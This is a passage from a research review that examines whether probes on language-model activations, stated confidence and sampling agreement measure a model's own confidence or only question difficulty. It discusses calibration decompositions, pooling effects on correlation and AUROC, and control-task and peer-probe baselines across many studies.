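| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 / 0.30 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

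If 55% of a model's answers are correct, giving every answer a confidence of 0.55 produces no calibration error, but it also has no resolution, because correct and incorrect answers get the same score. The stated confidence that Ghosh and colleagues measured was close to this.

The scores 0.95 and 0.60 are badly overconfident, but they carry the same information as 0.80 and 0.30. Anyone with some graded answers could correct them by replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.30. This is called recalibration, and training a probe on correctness does it automatically. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, a class that includes log loss, has a similar decomposition, so training on log loss rewards calibration as well as resolution. It is therefore unsurprising when a probe, which was trained on graded answers, is better calibrated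 than a model's own statements.

### Does the model know more than it says?

This matters for Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), who studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The model reads a question about a future event and some news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They trained probes with log loss to predict whether the answers were correct, and compared the best probe with the model's stated probabilities on 3,020 forecasts. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* concludes that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

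But the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. When the model stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. A probe could learn to output 0.70 and 0.44 in those cases even if the model were as overconfident internally as it is in words. The calibration gap therefore doesn't show whether the model fails at self-knowledge or self-report.

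A fairer comparison would recalibrate the stated probabilities on graded answers too. Sarfati and colleagues did this on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated statements had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. In forecasting, a probe on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, also beat stated confidence, by 0.783 to 0.691. So activations sometimes contain information about correctness that the stated number lacks, but that information could still be about the question rather than the model's confidence.

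Some of the other results suggest that much of the probes' success comes from detecting question difficulty. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster started reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point the activations are the same for every forecast the model makes on that question, so the score can't be confidence in a particular answer. It might be the model's forecast of its own success, or it might just as well be question difficulty. The forecaster was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on only 26–33% when they didn't. Its overall accuracy was about 37%, so roughly one question in eight must have had the answer in its articles. A probe that detected only this would have an AUROC of about 0.64, which would explain a good part of the probes' success, but not all of it.

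Sarfati and colleagues also altered the prompts by removing an article or adding a misleading one. In 84% of 1,792 such changes, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This is better evidence for the estimate claim than the calibration result is, because a measure of confidence should respond to evidence. But changing the articles also changes how easy the question looks. The researchers didn't alter the activations themselves, so they didn't test the use claim.

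*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* relies on correctness labels less directly. The study trains a "teacher" probe to predict correctness from activations recorded after the model answers. It then trains a "student" to predict the teacher's output from activations recorded before the answer. On factual questions, the student's average AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for a pre-answer probe trained directly on correctness and 0.756 for the teacher. The study describes this as transferring "metacognitive information", meaning information the model has about its own thinking.

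The same procedure would work on the two-topic model, which has no such information. With 25 graded answers, a direct probe would have to estimate each topic's success rate from about a dozen of them, and would typically be off by more than ten percentage points. A student would be trained on the teacher's outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and could learn to reproduce them. In the study's tests with few examples, the teacher had been trained on the full training set, so even a student with 25 examples benefited indirectly from many more graded answers.

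The study also compares probes with stated confidence and finds the probes better calibrated. But it selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the set. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right and always states 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on the usual questions, but its calibration error would be 0.25 on a selection where 65% of its answers are right. A probe trained on the same selection avoids this error because it learns the new success rate.

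When the study trained predictors in one domain, such as factual recall, and tested them in another, such as mathematics, calibration errors were between 0.55 and 0.63. This fits the idea that the predictors had learned how often the models succeed on particular kinds of question, though a model could also encode the same confidence estimate differently in different domains. The study included no interventions and no comparison with a classifier given only the text, so its evidence supports only the claim that correct answers can be predicted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns against concluding more from such evidence, since heuristics can produce good scores on self-evaluation tasks without access to internal states.

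### Altering the signal

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, intervened on activations, and their data also rule out the two-topic explanation. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They fed right and wrong answers to each question to eleven models and trained probes to tell which were right. The probes reached AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97. A probe that detected only the topic would score 0.5, because every question appears with both kinds of answer. Cho and colleagues also found that answer length alone barely predicted correctness (0.54) and that a probe still worked on reworded answers to new questions (0.926).

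Cho and colleagues define "confidence" as a model's internal representation of correctness, so by their definition a probe for correctness is also a probe for confidence. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, their detector scored 0.957 on answers the researchers supplied but only 0.688 on answers the model chose itself.

A more basic reason to doubt that the probe measures confidence is that it is trained to give wrong answers low scores, even when the model is confident in them. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) and two measures of output uncertainty had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64. Their plausible explanation is that models assert misconceptions confidently. If so, a measure of confidence should be high for those misconceptions, so the better the probe does on such questions, the more it looks like a measure of truth. Cho and colleagues stress that uncertainty and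 incorrectness are different, and they chose correctness labels because they wanted to detect errors.

They carried out three interventions:

- Steering along the probe's direction took Qwen2-7B's error rate from 61% at one end of the range to 52% at the other, a change of 9.1 points before rounding. Random directions had almost no effect.
- Erasure removed the direction from the activations, after which classifiers could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.
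- Distributed alignment search swapped part of the activations between right and wrong examples, to see how few dimensions would flip a classifier's verdict. Five or fewer were enough.

Only the steering experiment tested the model's behaviour. The other two measured how well a classifier performed on altered activations, and a classifier would also fail if someone erased the topic signal from the two-topic model. The steering result is good evidence that the direction affects which answers the model gives, but the researchers scored whether answers were right, not how sure the model was. Raising a model's confidence should make it hedge less or decline less often, and there is no obvious reason why it should make the answers more accurate. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is "causal and necessary", but they refer to correctness, not confidence. If their claim is about correctness,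 the steering evidence is fair support for a direction related to truth. For confidence, they have established the prediction claim, and much more firmly for supplied answers than for the model's own.

### When prediction is enough

The strongest objection to this argument is that most people who build these probes want to catch errors, and for that they need only prediction. In the two-topic example, a company could withhold every sports answer. This would reduce the share of wrong answers among those it shows from 45% to 20%, but it would also withhold 30 right ones. Sarfati and colleagues used the spread of a model's candidate answers to decide when the model could skip its written reasoning, which cut the generated text by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

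This reply seems right to me about error detection, and such results are easy to report without claiming more than prediction. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a model's code would work before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Adjusting for prompt length lowered this only to 0.842. Di Cicco concludes only that the activations contain a robust signal of eventual correctness, which is a claim about prediction.

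Even so, a company has some reason to care why its probe works. If an update raises the model's accuracy on sports questions to 80%, a topic probe may keep withholding good answers until someone retrains it. A probe that read the model's own estimate might adjust without retraining, provided the estimate kept up with the improvement and the model still encoded it the same way.

The distinction matters more when people claim that a model knew its answer was doubtful but didn't say so. Sarfati and colleagues suggest training models to state their internal confidence, perhaps by using the probe's scores as targets. This could well improve the stated numbers, but it could also improve them in the two-topic model, by teaching it to say "80%" for geography and "30%" for sports. An improvement therefore wouldn't show that the model had an estimate before training.

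## Do different measures of confidence agree?

If a model holds an estimate of its own chance of being right, several methods should detect it. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, read the probability it assigns to its answer, sample several answers to the same question and see how often they match, or train a probe. Because these methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them would count as convergent validity.

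Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.7, about 70% of its samples will be B, because the samples come from that distribution. Answer probability and sampling agreement therefore have to match here, so the match isn't evidence of anything else. A model that reported this probability accurately would also state 70% confidence, but nothing in the way it generates text guarantees that it will.

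### An audit of three measures

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe on the same questions. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before they had results. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four trained to follow instructions and one "base" model without that training. Three question sets tested factual recall (popular subjects, obscure subjects and a deliberately hard set), and three tested mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. Each set had 500 questions. The researchers call each of the 30 combinations of model and question set a "cell".

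To measure sampling agreement, they drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. Seven "Idaho", two "Texas" and one "Wyoming" give 0.80, and ten different answers give 2.30. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, and learned to predict whether a question's entropy was above the median for its cell. Its training target was therefore sampling disagreement, and correctness played no part.

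They asked for stated confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the three formats measure the same thing, they should put the questions in a similar order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair, and no pair came close:

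| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the replies also conflict with the models' choices to answer or pass. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. The models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or higher.

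Stated confidence didn't agree with the other measures either. Its rank correlation with the probe was only 0.086 across all cells. The probe and sampling agreement correlated moderately in most cells, but this is weak evidence of convergence because the researchers trained the probe to predict sampling disagreement.

On the 842 test questions that had all three measures, the models were right 28% of the time. A measure that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a resolution of 0.202 on these questions. The three measures compare as follows.

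| Measure | Resolution | Share of the maximum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

Other studies have ranked the measures differently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found sampling agreement a poor substitute for stated confidence in the two models it tested, because repeated samples often contained the same mistake. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions, and shows that the best-performing measure can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

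The probe's early signal on factual questions may reflect the wording of the questions rather than an internal check on whether the model knows the answer. The signal first appeared, on average, 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions, compared with 28% for mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that saw only the words of the question, weighted by rarity (TF-IDF). At the layer where the signal first appeared, the probe failed to beat this classifier in 9 of 11 factual cells. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on popular subjects, for example, the probe's AUROC at that layer was 0.796 and the classifier's was 0.838. The probe reached 0.879 at its best layer. It beat the classifier at some layer in every factual cell, but the researchers included only cells where it did.

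The difference in depth is uncertain. The pre-registered test of five depths was borderline (p = 0.052 on a permutation test). A finer test of 21 depths was much clearer (p = 0.004), but the researchers designed it after seeing the earlier result, and leaving out grade-school arithmetic cut the gap from 21 percentage points to 13.

The audit covers one family of small models, with 100 test questions per cell. Only 10 of the 30 cells contributed to the three-way comparison. The base model used only two of the five labels, so the researchers couldn't test whether instruction training changes how well the measures agree.

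### How pooling creates agreement

When Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each measure within each cell of the audit and then pooled the cells, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. A researcher who saw only the pooled figure could easily conclude that the two measures agree.

Calibration replaces each score with the success rate that usually goes with it. If a model answers "certain" to everything, its calibrated confidence in each cell is its success rate there. A weak probe's calibrated scores also stay close to that rate. Both measures are then high in easy cells and low in hard ones, even if they are unrelated within each cell. Before calibration, the probe's scores barely followed this pattern, because its training labels split each cell at its own median.

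The two-topic model from the previous section, which is right on 80% of geography questions and 30% of sports questions, makes the size of the effect easy to work out. Suppose two measures each scatter at random around 0.8 for geography and 0.3 for sports, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are unrelated within each topic. With equal numbers of questions, their pooled correlation is

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}} = \frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.01} \approx 0.86$$

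where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the topic averages and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance inside each topic. The measures correlate at 0 on geography, 0 on sports and 0.86 overall. A pooled correlation of 0.83 is therefore compatible with no agreement at all about which answers, within a topic, are more likely to be right.

AUROC has the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) splits it into comparisons between attempts at the same question and comparisons between different questions:

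$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{diff}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. A certainty score based on the model's token scores ranked the right attempt higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because those pairs made up about 99% of the total. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that $\lambda$ is zero in the usual design, which has one attempt per question, so the AUROC doesn't measure whether a score can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

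*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example. The study built a predictor of AI agent failure that used only the difficulty of each task, with no information about the attempt in progress. Its AUROC was 0.945 when pooled across tasks, but exactly 0.500, or chance, within tasks.

Pooling answers from different tasks can reverse a comparison between two measures. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared 35 uncertainty measures on 11,019 saved answers. In 238 pairs of measures, one measure beat the other on every individual task, but in 62 of those pairs, that measure lost under some mixture of the tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in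 every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

### Stated confidence and answer probability

Ghosh and colleagues left out answer probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The eight classification tasks had fixed answer options, so the probability of the chosen option was well defined and didn't depend on how the model phrased its answer. Each model stated its confidence as a rating from 0 to 10.

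They first averaged each measure within each combination of task, model and prompt. The averages correlated at 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Pooling the two groups raised the correlation to 0.48, because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher than base models on both measures.

Across individual questions within each combination, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

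Much of the disagreement seems to come from a lack of variation. Instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option and also rate their confidence near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues found that the measures agreed better when stated confidence was more spread out. For instance, the spread of ratings fell from 1.23 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in its Qwen3 successor, and the average correlation across comparable models in the two generations fell from 0.340 to 0.218. However, a wider spread doesn't make the ratings accurate, and it also went with larger gaps between stated confidence and answer probability.

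Low variation can't be the only cause, because irrelevant text also changed the ratings. Praise, criticism and nonsense placed before the question each raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with answer probability.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which many different internal states produce the same number. This is a reasonable description of the pattern, but it assumes that answer probability, which they acknowledge is only a proxy, reflects the model's internal confidence. The correlation would be just as low if stated confidence were a good measure and answer probability a bad one. The toaster result makes that less likely, because stated confidence rose when someone mentioned a toaster, which shouldn't affect a good measure of confidence in an answer.

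Two measures of confidence can be correlated and still differ in their average level. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the probability they gave their answers. Recalibration can remove such a gap if it is constant, but it can't fix a low correlation between the measures.

### Nearly constant answers

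One can check whether a measure varies before asking whether it agrees with other measures. Clinical psychologists do this routinely, and don't interpret the scores of someone who ticks "true" for every item on a personality test. The independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli has adapted the practice to language models.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study, tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, and two models never went below 50%. The probabilities of the answer tokens explained only a median of 6% of the variation in stated confidence in held-out tests. When asked to choose from ten verbal categories instead of giving a percentage, five of the seven models largely stopped answering the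 trivia questions, and their accuracy fell below 5%.

His screen divides the replies into high and low confidence and measures, among other things, how often the model is highly confident when it is wrong. The signal counts as invalid if that happens on at least 95% of errors and there are enough errors to be sure. All seven models failed. Still, their stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, so the few replies with confidence below the maximum carried some information.

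The word "invalid" overstates the result, because the verdict depends heavily on the screen's threshold between high and low confidence, which this study set at 50. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), which corrects an earlier version of the screen, reports that 24 of 33 larger models also failed with the threshold at 50, but 28 or 29 passed with it between 90 and 95. If a model fails at 50, an application can't usefully withhold answers whose stated confidence is below 50, but the difference between 90 and 98 may still be meaningful.

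For many large models, stated confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and stated their confidence. The AUROCs, which measure how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, ranged from 0.498 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The near-constant confidence of small models is therefore a poor guide to how larger models behave.

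Even among the larger models, two measures of confidence gave unrelated results. Twenty of the 33 had also taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. How well a model separated right from wrong answers on that test had a correlation of 0.00 with how well its stated percentages separated them. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its percentages had an AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B passed the keep-or-withdraw screen, but its percentages had an AUROC of 0.505, which is near chance.

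This comparison is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the two tests used different questions, and many models made too few mistakes on the keep-or-withdraw test for a stable result. Only 6 of the 20 verdicts were reliably the same when Cacioli used half the questions. Software errors can also create disagreement. An earlier version of the work reported that DeepSeek-R1 was most confident when wrong, but the program had logged 71 refusals to answer as confident errors.

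### Whose ability does stated confidence reflect?

Even if a model's stated confidence predicts its success, that confidence might be a judgement about how hard the question is for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* by asking 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code.

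On factual questions, the models' yes-or-no judgements largely followed one shared ranking of difficulty. The models differed mainly in where on that ranking they switched from "yes" to "no". If each model were judging its own knowledge, then when one says yes to a question and another says no, the model that says yes should answer correctly more often. Moran and Whiting tested this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

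The apparent exception in mathematics came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. Many of the reasoning models solved the problem when asked only whether they could.

The average judgement of all the models also tended to predict a model's success better than that model's own judgement did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for its own judgement, even after the researchers averaged 20 of its replies. Part of this advantage is expected from averaging over 20 models, because their errors partly cancel. But if a model had good private information about gaps in its knowledge, its own judgement should also have some advantage, and there was little sign of one.

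Moran and Whiting also correlated the shared ranking of confidence with a shared ranking of actual performance. On general knowledge, the correlation was 0.591 across all questions but fell to 0.230 when they removed those on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same judgement. They take this as a sign that confidence tracks difficulty well only in obvious cases. But some of the fall is statistical, because removing the extremes of two related quantities lowers their correlation. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than in the general population.

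These results count against *stated* confidence being specific to the model. The activations might still contain a model-specific estimate that was lost when the models answered only "yes" or "no". In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports and tested whether models could use information about their own confidence strategically. He found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in models released since early 2024, though with limited precision and only in some contexts.

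### What could explain the weak agreement?

The simplest explanation is that models are bad at reporting their confidence. Random noise is probably only a small part of this. Noise alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.60 between two formats to the 0.126 that Ghosh and colleagues observed only if both formats had a reliability of about 0.21. When Cacioli asked one large model, GLM-5, the same 598 questions three months apart, its stated confidence correlated at 0.71 between the two runs. The Qwen models are far smaller and may be less consistent, but a fixed habit fits the data better than noise does. For example, a model that answers "95" to almost every question gives highly repeatable reports that carry almost no information.

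Model size probably matters too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence was more stable across different ways of asking. If the measures disagree only because models report their confidence poorly, then stated confidence should agree more closely with answer probability and sampling agreement in models that report better, even among questions of similar difficulty.

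Another possibility is that the methods measure several real but different quantities. Sampling agreement reflects how varied a model's answers are. A model could give the same answer ten times because no alternative comes up, even if it has information that the answer is doubtful. A result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) fits this explanation. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, linear probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but the two corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

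That result is suggestive, but scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. They will be if activations that are high along one direction also tend to be high along the other. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to perpendicular, so the finding mainly rules out that the two directions are the same.

The explanation least favorable to the estimate claim is that the measures have no common source inside the model. Stated confidence might come from habits of phrasing, probe scores from the topic, and sampling agreement from how many plausible answers a question has. All three would still be somewhat higher on easy questions, so they would agree when easy and hard tasks were pooled but mostly disagree within a task. Stated confidence and the probe behaved much like this in the audit.

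Stronger agreement between some measures wouldn't rule this out either, if those measures use the same evidence. Two scores computed from the same ten samples, for example, will tend to agree whatever the samples reflect. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which tested uncertainty measures on automatic marking of students' work, found that measures within the same family were largely redundant.

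We can't yet tell which of these explanations is right, because most of the weak correlations involve stated confidence, often from small models that hardly vary it. These correlations are a good reason not to substitute one measure for another, but only weak evidence that a model has no internal confidence, since its internal confidence could vary even when its stated confidence hardly does.

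## Does the probe read the model or only the question?

When Moran and Whiting asked twenty models which questions they could answer, the replies to factual questions mostly followed one shared ranking of difficulty. A probe's scores might also track this shared difficulty. If a probe gives "Idaho" a low score because few models know about rodeo halls of fame, it would do so even for a model that had memorised the founding date. To support the estimate claim, a probe has to detect something about the particular model, and researchers have developed increasingly demanding tests of whether it does.

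### Control tasks

The oldest check guards against a different mistake, crediting the model with something the probe learned by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. A probe with enough parameters can memorise that "dog" is a noun, whatever ELMo represents about grammar.

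To measure this, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might become an adverb, and would then be an adverb everywhere. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so we can learn much less about ELMo from its slightly higher accuracy.

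*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the activations contribute nothing to success on a control task. The probe it tested scored 74.48% on random labels, even though the study's other checks suggested that the probe was highly selective.

A bigger problem for confidence research is that questions, unlike words, usually don't recur. If a researcher marks answers right or wrong at random and tests the probe on new questions, memorising the marks can't help, so any probe will have a control AUROC of about 0.5. The two-topic model from earlier has no confidence at all, but its probe passes this control easily, scoring 0.75 on the real marks and 0.5 on random ones.

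A better control shuffles the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, so they were detecting more than position.

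In the two-topic example, shuffling the marks within each topic leaves the success rates at 80% for geography and 30% for sports. The control probe therefore also scores 0.75, and selectivity falls to zero, which shows that the topic probe reads only the topic. But this works only if the researcher knows which groups to shuffle within, and nobody has a complete list of what makes questions hard.

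### Predicting success from the question

A classifier that sees only the text can find many of these clues without anyone listing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best such baseline:

$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{probe peak} - \text{strongest baseline}$$

The baselines include always guessing the more common outcome, a classifier based on word frequencies, and classifiers based on features such as the question's length, capitalised words and subject. Ghosh and colleagues' audit used a word-frequency baseline for the same purpose. "Probe peak" means the probe's score at its best layer, which can slightly overstate its performance because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

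Another approach is to remove a suspected clue from the activations. Di Cicco did this for prompt length in his code-correctness probe. He fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, then kept only the differences between the actual and predicted values. But prompt length is only one sign of difficulty, so the probe could still use others.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a more capable model, sBERT, to turn each question into a vector. With only 22.7 million parameters, sBERT is too small to store many facts, but it captures what a question is about well. A classifier given only these vectors predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

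Some of the clues have little to do with knowledge. A model that guesses will get about half of all two-option questions right, so a classifier can do well by recognising the format. A classifier can also learn which kinds of question are affected by grading mistakes. For example, if the answer key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark other correct answers wrong.

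On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the sBERT classifier scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888, a difference of 0.062. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training questions, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703, and the difference doubled to 0.128. They conclude that the probe relies more on information about the model when the question offers fewer shortcuts. However, a baseline of 0.826 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.576. The probe closed 35% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in the original test and 30% in the harder one, so its contribution may hardly have changed.

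Another of their results is better evidence that much of the probe's performance depended on the question's subject. They told Llama to answer in one word and used only the highest probabilities it gave to the first token. This measure scored 0.692 on familiar subjects, far below the probe, but 0.731 on unfamiliar ones, slightly above it. A handful of probabilities can hardly encode a question's subject, so the measure's score didn't fall when the subjects changed.

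### Predicting success from the answer

Once a model has started writing, a fair baseline should also use that text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a signal that distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same question in activations over the first 48 tokens of each attempt. The probe picked the right attempt in 71% of 237 pairs, but a word-frequency classifier given the same tokens picked it in 76%, so the signal was available in the text itself.

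Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same problem when small models wrote out the conclusion that followed from a set of premises. A classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the errors were often visible in the answer itself. Before the model wrote anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new problems better than every probe.

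Bad grading can make a probe seem to detect correctness when it doesn't. Villuri and colleagues first marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion. Longer answers tend to contain more keywords, so a probe can partly predict these marks by detecting length. Their probe reached 0.856 on these marks, while the visible features reached 0.870. Testing on new problems didn't reveal the mistake, because the grader was biased in the same way there. When two stronger language models regraded the answers by a strict standard, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that the keyword method had passed were not strictly correct.

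Probes did outperform the alternatives when the model's visible answer carried no information. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 proposed conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training set. A baseline that measured word overlap between the conclusion and the premises reached 0.759.

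Even here, most of the information was also in the model's output. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the margin almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980). *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly found that measures based on output probabilities detected errors better than probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, though a probe can be used before the model answers.

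The probe's better performance is also little evidence that it reads confidence. Since the model always answered "YES", it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so a probe for validity and a probe for the model's success would have had identical training labels. A probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different developer, reached 0.990 on the same trials. If the activations of two unrelated models contain the same signal, it is more likely to be a judgement about the logic than Qwen's estimate of its own chance of being right.

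### Predicting success from another model

A small text classifier is a weak baseline. Llama probably represents questions better than sBERT does, so a probe on Llama might win only because its activations contain more information about which questions are hard for models in general. A peer probe is a stronger test because it predicts one model's correctness from the activations of another model given the same question. If the two models have similar ability, the peer's activations should indicate which questions are hard about as well as the target's do, but the peer probe has no access to the knowledge stored in the target model.

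*Looking Inward* (2024) made a related comparison in research on introspection. It found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations were more accurate than other models trained on the same records to predict that behaviour.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for predicting correctness. They trained two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict from an exam question whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked just as well. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which predictor was better informed.

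Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment where the predictors also saw the answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own record of right and wrong answers and another on the records of eight models. The second copy was better at predicting Qwen3-8B's correctness, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853). This is good evidence that predicting correctness is largely a general skill. But a predictor that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out that a model's activations contain information specific to that model.

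### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that comparisons like these obscured a real difference because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose Gemma's activations contain private information about whether Gemma will answer correctly. If Gemma and Llama usually get the same questions right and wrong, a probe on Gemma can use that information to predict Llama's success too, and may do as well as a probe on Llama itself.

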